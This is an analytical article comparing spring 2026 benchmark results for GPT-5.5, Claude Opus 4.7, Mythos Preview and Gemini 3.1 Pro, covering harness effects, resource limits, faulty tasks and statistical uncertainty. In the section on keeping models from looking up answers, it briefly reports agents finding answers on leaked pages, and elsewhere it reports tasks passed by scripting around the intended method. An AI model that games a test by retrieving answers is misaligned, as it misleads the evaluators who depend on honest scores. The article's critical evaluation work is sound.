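OpenAI's launch table thus compares GPT-5.5 in Codex, a tool built for OpenAI's models, with Opus 4.7 in a general-purpose tool. GPT-5.5's 82.7% is the relevant figure for a customer who plans to use Codex, but it is less useful to a company that wants to build either model into its own software. Opus 4.7's 69.4% also doesn't show how well the model works in Claude Code, where many of its customers would use it.

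### Faulty tasks

On 6 May, two weeks after GPT-5.5's release, the Terminal-Bench team (2026) published version 2.1, which fixes 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine of the 28 relied on something online that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. In `query-optimize`, for example, the model was told to write a database query for PostgreSQL, but the tests were written for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

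Buchanan, Linderman and Re describe the audit behind these fixes in *Benchmarks as Software*. The audit combined automated checks with a language model as a judge. They compared 19 agents (each a model paired with a harness) on both versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

The overall ranking was stable between versions 2.0 and 2.1, but close entries could still change places. Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points in Claude Code and only 0.9 in Terminus-2, so Claude Code replaced Terminus-2 as its better harness. GPT-5.4 gained 1.3 points in Codex, so its lead over Opus 4.6 in Claude Code shrank from 18 points to about 7.

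### Time limits

Terminal-Bench sets its time limits in real minutes, so a model that produces text slowly can take fewer steps before the limit. The speed of the company's servers therefore affects the score. For this reason, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview through the same service that its customers use.

GPT-5.5 seems especially likely to hit the time limits. In Vals AI's test it took 38 minutes, against 11 for Opus 4.7 and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also cost $1.82 per task, almost twice Opus 4.7's $0.98. In *bench*, the programmer ibetitsmike (2026) set up nightly Terminal-Bench runs. GPT-5.5 kept timing out at xhigh, so he lowered it to high and left Opus 4.7 at xhigh.

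To measure how much Mythos Preview could gain from more time, Anthropic reran the benchmark with a four-hour limit, roughly four times the original, and with the version 2.1 corrections available at the time. Mythos Preview's score rose from 82.0% to 92.1%, or about nine more tasks. GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, or about six more. The gap grew from 13.7 points to 16.8, which is three times its standard error, so the time limits are unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.4.

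Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limits together, so its results don't show how much each change mattered. In Snorkel AI's figures, GPT-5.4 gained only 1.3 points in Codex from the corrections, so most of its seven-point gain in Anthropic's test probably came from the extra time. But even after that gain, it scored just below the 76.0% that Snorkel AI lists for it in Codex on the uncorrected version. Something in Anthropic's setup may have slowed GPT-5.4 down, and the longer limit may have made up for it. Different testers can evidently get results about seven points apart with the same model and the same tool.

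Anthropic had more trouble with Gemini 3.1 Pro and left it out of the four-hour comparison. The company's own tests matched the reported scores in February, but by April it struggled to reproduce them. It doesn't say why, though the changes on the internet that broke nine of the tasks may be part of the reason.

### Memory and processing power

The containers' computing resources also affect the score. Anthropic's engineering post *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six configurations, from the least generous resource allowance to the most. The scores at these two extremes differed by six percentage points, or about five tasks. If resources made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

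Extra resources help in two ways, according to the summary in ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to about three times the recommended amount, they mainly prevent accidental failures. For example, a brief spike in memory use can exceed the container's limit and end an attempt even though the model did nothing wrong. Beyond that level, the model can solve tasks that it couldn't solve before. It might, for instance, install a large software package or use a method that needs a lot of memory.

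A tester who allows more memory therefore runs a somewhat easier test. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a note on the same experiment, advises skepticism about gaps of less than three points unless the testers publish their configurations. This advice applies to GPT-5.5's 0.7-point lead over Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7's 0.9-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro.

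For both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic guaranteed each container the recommended resources and let it use up to three times as much. OpenAI's launch page doesn't describe the resources GPT-5.5 had. If OpenAI matched the most generous configuration in the experiment, the difference in resources would probably account for less than six points, because Opus 4.7 already had enough to avoid many of the accidental failures. Even six points would be less than half of GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7.

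### GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the same harness

Both models have results in Terminus-2 from Vals AI's test on version 2.0 and from the public leaderboard for version 2.1, which Anthropic used in its system card for Opus 4.8. The last row below shows each model's result in its maker's own tool, taken from Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard.

| Version and harness | GPT-5.5 (%) | Opus 4.7 (%) | Gap (points) |
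|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, GPT-5.5 probably in Codex, Opus 4.7 in Terminus-2 | 82.7 | 69.4 | 13.3 |
| 2.0, both in Terminus-2 | 73.2 | 68.5 | 4.7 |
| 2.1, both in Terminus-2 | 78.2 | 66.1 | 12.1 |
| 2.1, GPT-5.5 in Codex, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 83.2 | 68.9 | 14.3 |

GPT-5.5 leads in every comparison, but the size of its lead in Terminus-2 is uncertain. In Vals AI's test, it leads by four tasks, which is about a third of the original gap and could easily be due to chance. On the version 2.1 leaderboard, it leads by 11 tasks, about nine-tenths of the original gap.

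Between the two tests, GPT-5.5's score rose by five points and Opus 4.7's fell by more than two. The corrections may explain some of this, because they loosened limits that were too tight on eight tasks. That should help slow models most, and GPT-5.5 took more than three times as long as Opus 4.7 in Vals AI's test. The effort levels may also have differed. The leaderboard ran Opus 4.7 at max and GPT-5.5 at xhigh, but Vals AI's table doesn't list effort levels.

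A third result suggests that GPT-5.5 can do even worse in Terminus-2. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used GPT-5.5 in an unmodified Terminus-2 as its starting point. The model solved 21 of 36 tasks from version 2.0, or 58.3%. The tasks were balanced in difficulty, but a sample of 36 has a standard error of about eight points, so this result is weak evidence against the higher scores.

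The leaderboard is the better guide to the size of the lead because it uses the corrected tasks and five attempts at each. It gives margins of ±2.4 points for GPT-5.5 and ±2.7 for Opus 4.7 in Terminus-2. These are only about half the standard errors from the formula, so they probably cover just the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. The 12-point lead is much larger than these margins, so GPT-5.5 is better at these 89 tasks. It is less certain that GPT-5.5 would be as far ahead on other command-line work, because the lead is only 1.8 times the standard error from the formula.

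The last row is more relevant in practice, because many customers use these models in the makers' own tools. Claude Code added less than three points to Opus 4.7's score, and Codex added about five to GPT-5.5's. A programmer choosing between the two products in May 2026 therefore had good reason to prefer GPT-5.5 for this kind of work, if they could accept the longer running time and higher cost.

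The companies' own scores on version 2.1 are higher than the leaderboard's. In June OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5, according to R&D World, but the model scored 83.4% in Codex on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Anthropic's best figure for Opus 4.8 was 3.8 points above that model's leaderboard score in Claude Code. Comparing one company's own figure with a rival's leaderboard score would favor the first company by four or five points.

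Mythos Preview's apparent tie with GPT-5.5 also becomes a lead when both models use the Terminus-2 harness. Mythos Preview scored 82.0% there, and GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% in Vals AI's test of the same version. The gap is almost nine points, or about eight tasks. Mythos Preview was probably the stronger model in Terminus-2, but its lead is only 1.4 times the standard error, and the two results come from different testers. The Codex harness may have raised GPT-5.5's score enough to match Mythos Preview's.

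Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remain too close to separate. Vals AI puts Opus 4.7 ahead by 1.1 points. On version 2.1 in Terminus-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads by 4.2 points in Anthropic's table, with 70.3%, but trails by half a point in Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard, with 65.6%.

### Where the benchmark stands now

Version 2.1 has since become too easy for the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in Codex in September 2026, and Snorkel AI and Vals AI have archived the benchmark. Its developers had already moved on to Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 harder tasks. The best models scored about 34% on it at its release, and Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7's direct successor, scored 21.1%.

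Terminal-Bench 4.0 then dealt with the two problems that make the spring scores hard to compare. Its developers gave every task a limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. They also followed the method in Anthropic's engineering post to set memory and processing power: they ran the tasks with plenty of resources, then chose a level that doesn't affect the score. They removed eight tasks, including two that every model in the latest generation solved in all five attempts and two whose solutions had become public. Under their new numbering rules, any change to the tasks or their resources means a new major version, and testers must rerun the models.

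On version 4.1, Snorkel AI lists a system called Copilot Fusion first at 71.2%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8% each.

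## GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam: answering expert questions

GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam consist of questions that each have one short answer, already worked out by an expert. The four models score within a point of one another on GPQA Diamond but up to 15 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam, where their order depends on whether they are allowed to search the web and run code.

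### GPQA Diamond

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. David Rein and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2023, and called it "Google-proof" because they wanted questions that a clever person can't answer by searching the web. People who had a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry, or were working toward one, wrote multiple-choice questions in their own field. Other experts in the field then tried the questions, and so did highly skilled people from other fields, who could use the web freely. These outsiders spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

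The labs use a subset of GPQA called Diamond, which has 198 questions. Anthropic describes them as questions that experts in the field get right and most non-experts get wrong. Grading is simple because the harness only checks which option the model chose.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. The four models are within about two questions of each other. Mythos Preview's 94.5% is about 187 correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.3%) and Opus 4.7 (94.2%) are less than one question behind, and GPT-5.5's 93.6% is about 185.

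The standard error of each score is about 1.7 points, almost twice the spread. As on the coding tests, this probably overstates the uncertainty in comparing the models, since they all answered the same questions. But suppose Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 agreed on 196 questions and differed only on the other two. If the models were equally good, one of them would still get both of those questions right half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time.

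Scores here depend more on the tester's setup than on the choice of model. Artificial Analysis tested Opus 4.7 at max effort and got 91.4%, which is 2.8 points below Anthropic's figure. That difference equals between five and six questions, and is about three times the gap between the best and worst of the four models. Anthropic averaged ten trials for Opus 4.7 and five for Mythos Preview, so luck in a single run is unlikely to have raised Anthropic's figures much. A different prompt or way of reading the model's answer could explain why the two testers' scores differ.

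GPQA Diamond no longer separates these models. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by only 3.2 points on it, even though it leads by 16.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

Faulty questions may leave models even less room to improve. Mythos Preview misses about 11 questions in an average trial. If the answer key is wrong on some of them, correct answers are marked wrong. Diamond's selection rule should have removed many such questions, because the experts who checked a question had to arrive at its author's answer. But experts can share a mistake, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI estimates how many of the 198 questions are faulty. If five were, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97.5%, three points more than Mythos Preview.

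### How Humanity's Last Exam works

According to Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because models were quickly reaching near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the exam's paper published in *Nature*, gives the example of MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge on which models now score above 90%. The new exam was much harder. In the paper *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in early 2025.

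The exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, from mathematics and medicine to the humanities. Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, contributors received $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question was accepted could become a co-author of the paper. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short answer, such as a number or a name. About 14%, or 350 questions, include a diagram or figure that the model has to understand.

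Scale AI published an example question from ecology about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, inside the sheet of tissue that attaches one of the tail muscles. The answer must be the number of paired tendons this bone supports.

Very few people could answer that without looking it up, and a general web search is unlikely to help much. The answer is easy to check, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the model knew the anatomy, worked it out from related birds, or guessed a small number and got lucky.

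Simple text matching doesn't work for short answers, because "two", "2" and "two pairs" might all mean the same thing, so the testers use a second language model to grade them. Scale AI gives the response and the correct answer to OpenAI's o3-mini, which extracts the final answer and checks whether it matches. Scale AI warns that a different grader or prompt could change the result in borderline cases, such as an answer with fewer decimal places than the key, and asks testers to publish the grader and prompt they used.

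Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to grade Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI's launch page doesn't name a grader. The choice of grader probably affects only a small share of answers, but one point on this exam is just 25 questions, so a strict grader and a lenient one could easily produce scores a point apart.

### The scores

The scores below come from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5, except those for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview.

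| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain from tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1 | 57.2 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 42.7 | 58.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 |

With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Without tools, Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.7 by 9.9 points, seven times the standard error of the difference, and Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 5.5 points, almost four times. Chance is very unlikely to explain either lead. Opus 4.7's 2.5-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is less certain, at 1.8 times the standard error.

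Opus 4.7 is second to Mythos Preview without tools, but with tools it also falls behind both of OpenAI's Pro models. It trails GPT-5.4 Pro by four points (100 questions), almost three times the standard error, and GPT-5.5 Pro by 2.5 points. It stays ahead of the standard GPT-5.5, but its lead shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.5.

### Why tools help some models more

A model that scores higher without tools has fewer questions left to gain, so it is fairer to compare the gain from tools with the number of questions the model missed without them. GPT-5.4 Pro's net gain equals 28% of the questions it had missed, and GPT-5.5 Pro's equals 25%. The figure is 18% for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, 15% for Opus 4.7 and 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two GPT Pro models' larger gains therefore aren't just a result of lower scores without tools.

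Skill at searching is one possible reason. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the two Pro models scored about 90% and Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 83.7% and also gained more from tools on Humanity's Last Exam. But Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit this explanation, because it scored 85.9% on BrowseComp and gained the least from tools of any model in the table.

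The tools may also have differed. Anthropic gave its models web search, a tool for opening pages, code execution and a way to call these tools from programs they wrote. Code can help with a long calculation even when the web has nothing useful. OpenAI's launch page lists the with-tools scores but doesn't describe the tools, so a better search engine or a larger budget could account for part of the Pro models' gain.

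Anthropic's two models also had different token limits. Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens per question. Every 50,000 tokens, the harness condensed the earlier work so that the model could continue, a method called context compaction. Opus 4.7 had a limit of one million tokens and no compaction.

This difference probably mattered little. Opus 4.7 used about 55,000 tokens per question at max effort, far below its limit. Its gap to Mythos Preview is also almost the same with tools (10.0 points) as without them (9.9).

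### The Pro models and the "best reported version"

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as a model for harder questions and work that needs more accuracy. It costs $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, six times the price of GPT-5.5. Its output tokens cost about seven times as much as Opus 4.7's.

On Humanity's Last Exam, paying more for a Pro model raises the score little unless the model has tools. GPT-5.5 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 1.7 points without tools and by 5.0 points with them. GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 also grows with tools, from 2.9 points to 6.6. A likely reason is that a longer search might find a fact the model is missing, such as a detail about hummingbird tendons, which longer reasoning can't supply.

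With tools, GPT-5.5 Pro also scored 1.5 points lower than the older Pro model. That difference is about the size of its standard error, so it may be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that GPT-5.5 Pro was the better choice for questions like these.

Whether Opus 4.7 beat OpenAI on this exam thus depends on which OpenAI model a table includes. In a footnote to the Opus 4.7 launch post, Anthropic says that it compared against the "best reported model version available via API" for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On this exam, the OpenAI version was GPT-5.4 Pro. This rule favors OpenAI, which makes any lead for Opus 4.7 more convincing, but it can mislead a reader who takes "GPT-5.4" to mean the standard model.

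The Natural 20 newsletter's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* summarizes a VentureBeat scorecard and lists Humanity's Last Exam among the tests that "GPT-5.4 wins". That is true only of GPT-5.4 Pro with tools. Without tools, the Pro model is 4.2 points behind Opus 4.7. The standard GPT-5.4 is behind Opus 4.7 both with and without tools, so a customer paying for that model would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the summary.

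Anthropic didn't follow the same rule nine days earlier, in the table for Mythos Preview. That table lists the standard GPT-5.4, which Mythos Preview beats by 12.6 points with tools. Its lead over GPT-5.4 Pro, the best OpenAI model at the time, is about half that, at 6.0 points. Mythos Preview is still clearly first, since the smaller lead is more than four times its standard error.

### Keeping models from looking up the answers

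A model that can search the web may find Humanity's Last Exam online, so Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss it, both in search results and when the model tried to open them directly. The published blocklist includes the exam's dataset page, a repository called HLE_PDF, several blog posts and an article on the Chinese news site 36Kr.

No such list can be complete, because people keep writing about the exam. As a second safeguard, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 read the record of every attempt and flag any where the model seemed to have taken the answer from a page about the exam. Anthropic then marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

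This rule may be too strict, since a model that came across the answer might have solved the question anyway. According to the changelog of its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 cases on BrowseComp in which a group of cooperating agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. It blocked the leaked pages and reran the questions, and the agents still got eight right. For the best single agent, it marked three newly found cases wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

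Those corrections were tiny, and the ones on Humanity's Last Exam may have been too, but Anthropic doesn't report how many answers it re-graded there. OpenAI doesn't state on its launch page whether it blocked any pages or re-graded any answers. GPT-5.4 Pro leads Opus 4.7 by 100 questions, so looked-up answers could explain the whole lead only if OpenAI's run had about 100 more of them than Anthropic's, which seems like a lot given the BrowseComp figures. But GPT-5.5 Pro leads by only about 63 questions, and even 30 looked-up answers would cut that lead to a size that could easily be due to chance.

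Models may also have seen the questions in training, which blocking web pages can't prevent. GPQA has been public since 2023 and Humanity's Last Exam since early 2025. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview estimates memorization for several other benchmarks but not for these two. Anthropic could have tested for memorization by rewriting some of the questions, as it did for CharXiv. Without such a test, it's unclear how much of the no-tools scores comes from memorized questions rather than knowledge of the subjects.

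### Effort

Anthropic also ran Opus 4.7 once, with tools, at each of its five effort levels. AllThings.How gives the same scores in its summary of the model's system card.

| Effort level | Score with tools (%) | Tokens used, about |
|---|---|---|
| low | 43.0 | 5,000 |
| medium | 48.4 | 12,000 |
| high | 53.2 | 22,000 |
| xhigh | 55.4 | 30,000 |
| max | 54.7 | 55,000 |

Raising Opus 4.7's effort from low to xhigh adds 12.4 points to its score, nearly as much as the 13.3-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview, the lowest- and highest-scoring of the four models with tools. At medium effort, Opus 4.7 would come last among them. At low effort, it scores lower with tools than its published 46.9% without them, so web access doesn't make up for too little reasoning.

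Each step up in effort also yields less improvement. Going from low to medium adds 5.4 points for about 7,000 more tokens, while going from high to xhigh adds 2.2 points for about 8,000 more. From xhigh to max, the number of tokens nearly doubles and the score falls by 0.7 points.

AllThings.How concludes that extra computation beyond xhigh brings "diminishing or negative returns". It is right about diminishing returns, but negative returns are doubtful because the drop is only about 18 questions, or half the standard error of the difference, and each score comes from a single run. Max effort may be slightly better, slightly worse or the same, but a customer with questions like these has no reason to pay for it.

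Anthropic's headline figure is the max score, although the xhigh score was higher. This counts in the company's favor, since luck would have slightly inflated the published number if it had chosen the best of five results. The choice of setting can also affect comparisons with rivals. If Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran at "high", had a higher setting and gained as much from it as Opus 4.7 did between high and xhigh, it would pass GPT-5.5 and come within about a point of Opus 4.7.

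### Wrong answers in the exam

The exam's organizers wanted questions that the best models of the time couldn't answer. A question with a mistake in its answer key meets that requirement, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. A contest for the hardest questions is therefore likely to attract some faulty ones, and reviewers may not know enough about a narrow subject to notice the mistakes.

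*HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit and revision of the exam, sorts the defects by where they occur. A question can be ambiguous, contradict itself, rest on a factual error or leave out a condition the solver needs. Sometimes a later theoretical result has made the question invalid. The official answer can be wrong, incomplete or too vague to check. Notation errors can change the meaning of the question or the answer.

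The audit also covers the explanations that accompany the official answers. Some apply a rule from one field in another where it doesn't hold, and others contain a subtle mistake. A bad explanation doesn't affect a model's score as long as the official answer is right, because the grader compares only final answers. Faults in the questions and answers do affect the score. For example, if the official answer gives only one of two solutions to an equation, the grader may reject a response that gives both.

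In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If the share were that high throughout the exam, a model that knew every true answer would score only about 71%.

At least one later model, Claude Fable 5.2, has scored higher than that, with 74.2% using tools, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The share of wrong official answers is probably lower in other subjects, such as mathematics, where an answer is easier to check. Some of the disputed answers may also be right. Models may sometimes give the official answer even when it is wrong, because they share the question writer's misconception or have seen the answer key.

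For the comparison among the spring models, wrong answers matter less than one might expect. Suppose the key is wrong on a share f of the questions, and a model gives the true answer to a share a of all questions, faulty or not. If the model never happens to match a wrong key, its score s is

s = (1 − f) × a

The same factor applies to every model, so their order stays the same and the gaps between them shrink. If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, Mythos Preview's 9.9-point lead over Opus 4.7 without tools would correspond to a true lead of 11 points. The formula fails if some models match wrong answers more often than others, which could happen if one had memorized the key. It also assumes that the wrong answers are spread evenly across subjects. If most of them are in chemistry and biology, a model especially strong in those subjects loses more points than its rivals.

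Differences between testers are a more immediate concern. Artificial Analysis got 42.3% for Opus 4.7 at max effort, 4.6 points below Anthropic's no-tools score. That gap is larger than Opus 4.7's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro and nearly as large as its lead over GPT-5.5. Comparing Artificial Analysis's figure for Opus 4.7 with Google DeepMind's own 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro would put Gemini ahead.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis's October 2026 post *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. This score can't be compared with the spring scores, which are for the full exam.

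## OSWorld-Verified: operating a computer

OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored within 1.6 points of one another. Anthropic's harness fix in May raised Opus 4.7's score by three times that gap.

### Zooming out of a spreadsheet

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version of the benchmark. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can reset afterwards. The machine has the Ubuntu operating system and real programs, such as the Chrome browser, the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice. Many tasks begin partway through a piece of work, with files already open.

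Epoch AI describes one such task in its review of the benchmark. A spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom, and the user says the cells are too big and asks the model to "zoom out a little bit". The harness sends the model this request and a screenshot. The model has to find the zoom control, work out its position in pixels and reply with an action, such as a click at those coordinates. It can also drag, scroll, type and press key combinations. The harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches the step limit.

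A script written for the task then checks the final state of the machine. Here it checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so the model can use any method. The model also passes if it clicks the wrong spot on the zoom bar and shrinks the sheet to an impractical 10%.

Most tasks are about this small. The median task takes at least six actions, and only 5% take more than 50. About 8% are impossible by design, usually because the program lacks the feature the user asks for. The model passes these by identifying them as impossible.

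### The Verified revision and the human score

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, released the Verified version in July 2025. About ten people had spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems, according to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Many of the reports came from companies that test their own models on OSWorld, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

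Some tasks had broken because websites changed their layout or began to block automated visitors. Others failed during setup. In one, the harness pressed the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document, which didn't work if LibreOffice was still loading. Some grading scripts also rejected valid answers. If a user asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, for example, the script should accept the result whether or not the model also changed the empty line between them.

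XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the scripts and reworded instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that most of the instructions had changed. Either way, scores from before July 2025 aren't comparable with later ones.

The benchmark has 369 tasks, but most testers leave out eight that need a Google Drive account, so the usual number is 361.

People solved 72.36% of the original tasks. All six models in the table below score higher, and gentic.news, a site that tracks AI agents, calls that figure the "human-expert baseline". But Xie and colleagues tested computer science students who had never used the software before, and someone who uses LibreOffice every day would probably do better. The students also worked on the 2024 tasks, so some of their failures may have been caused by faulty tasks that XLANG Lab has since repaired.

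### Three models within six tasks

The scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI's launch table. Mythos Preview's score comes from Anthropic's system card, and Opus 4.6's from Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's launch table has a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the table below uses the one Google DeepMind published in May. The last two columns assume 361 tasks, and the standard errors use the same formula as before.

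| Model | OSWorld-Verified (%) | Tasks solved, about | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6 | 287 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 284 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0 | 282 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2 | 275 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | 271 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7 | 262 | 2.3 |

The task counts are approximate because some scripts award partial credit.

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 0.7 points, or two or three tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, so two equally good models would differ by at least 0.7 points about four times in five. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.7 by 1.6 points, which is about six tasks, or half the standard error. The standard error is probably an overestimate because the models attempted the same tasks, but the gaps are too small for that to matter much. The three leaders' scores are too close to justify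 ranking them.

Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.6, a difference of about 19 tasks. This gain is more likely to be real because it is 1.7 times the standard error.

### Steps, runs and harnesses

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the benchmark's default settings, with a 1080p screen and at most 100 steps per task. The score is the model's success rate on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.7 doesn't give the conditions for this test. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, but its launch page gives no screen resolution, step limit or number of runs.

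The step limit can make a large difference to scores. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that XLANG Lab has verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, scored 42.9% there with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The gain above 100 steps may be small. The agent CoACT-1 gained only 0.9 points when its limit rose from 100 to 150, though that is still more than GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7.

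Scores also vary between runs. Across ten runs of Agent S3, a system built on GPT-5, the standard deviation was 1.5 points. If OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 only once, a second run could easily have scored below Opus 4.7.

The harness matters more than either of these. The May fix raised Opus 4.7's score by about 17 tasks, to 82.8%. That put it 3.2 points above Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers more capable. But Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview before the fix, so the comparison isn't fair. The revised score is also 4.1 points above GPT-5.5's, but that gap is still only 1.4 times the standard error.

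Other companies have built agents around these models, with similar effects. On Yutori's list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% in Pointer's agent, which could also run code. That 9.4-point difference is larger than the gap between the first and last models in the table above. Opus 4.7 scored 83.6% in Pointer's agent, only 2.1 points more than the cheaper Sonnet. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3% in Laiye's agent in April. In August, the list had no verified result for any of the four models without an outside company's agent, so their published scores come from the laboratories' own tests.

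### Did sharper images help Opus 4.7?

Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, or about 3.75 megapixels. According to Anthropic, that is more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models accepted, which puts their limit below 1.25 megapixels. A 1080p screenshot has about 2.07 megapixels, so Opus 4.7 can process it at full resolution, while Opus 4.6 had to use a copy with at most 60% of the pixels. That reduction might blur small icons or labels on a crowded toolbar.

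The most striking evidence that this helped comes from XBOW, which uses AI to test computer systems for security weaknesses. Its chief executive, Oege de Moor, reported that Opus 4.7 scored 98.5% on XBOW's own test of visual acuity, against 54.5% for Opus 4.6. In his comment, which Anthropic published with the launch, de Moor didn't describe the images or say how many there were. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from sharper images and how much from other improvements in the model.

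The public benchmark ScreenSpot-Pro comes closer to separating them. It has 1,581 tasks in which a model must find a button or other element in a screenshot of a professional program. On average, the element covers less than 0.1% of the screen. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 57.7% without tools. BestHub's *Claude Opus 4.7’s Visual and Long‑Context Leap* gives Opus 4.7 scores of 69.0% at low resolution and 79.5% and 87.6% at high resolution. Anthropic's launch chart lists 87.6% as the result with tools, so 79.5% is presumably the result without them.

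If so, Opus 4.7 was 11.3 points better than Opus 4.6 even at low resolution, and sharper images added another 10.5 points, about half the total improvement.

Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 on ScreenSpot-Pro was much smaller with tools, at 4.5 points. Opus 4.6 already scored 83.1% when it could run Python code, probably because the code let it crop and enlarge parts of the picture. Anthropic's OSWorld harness has a zoom tool that serves the same purpose, so resolution probably explains only part of the 5.3-point gain on OSWorld.

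In older tests on OSWorld, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, did better with higher-resolution screenshots when it had no other input. But that test used only a tenth of the tasks, and GPT-4V solved about 5% of the full set from screenshots alone. Misplaced clicks occurred in more than three quarters of the failures they examined. A model that succeeds on 78% of the tasks has less to gain from seeing the buttons more clearly. Anthropic could measure the effect directly by running Opus 4.7 on OSWorld-Verified twice, once with screenshots shrunk to the old limit, but its launch post has no such comparison.

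### Scripts, guesses and faulty checks

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at using a mouse. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and found that a model could complete about 15% of the tasks using only the command line. In another 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. One reviewer examined every task, and the other checked a sample.

For example, in one task the model must fill each blank cell in a range with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a model can edit the file with a few lines of Python without losing credit when a script checks the result. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness had no separate tool for running code.

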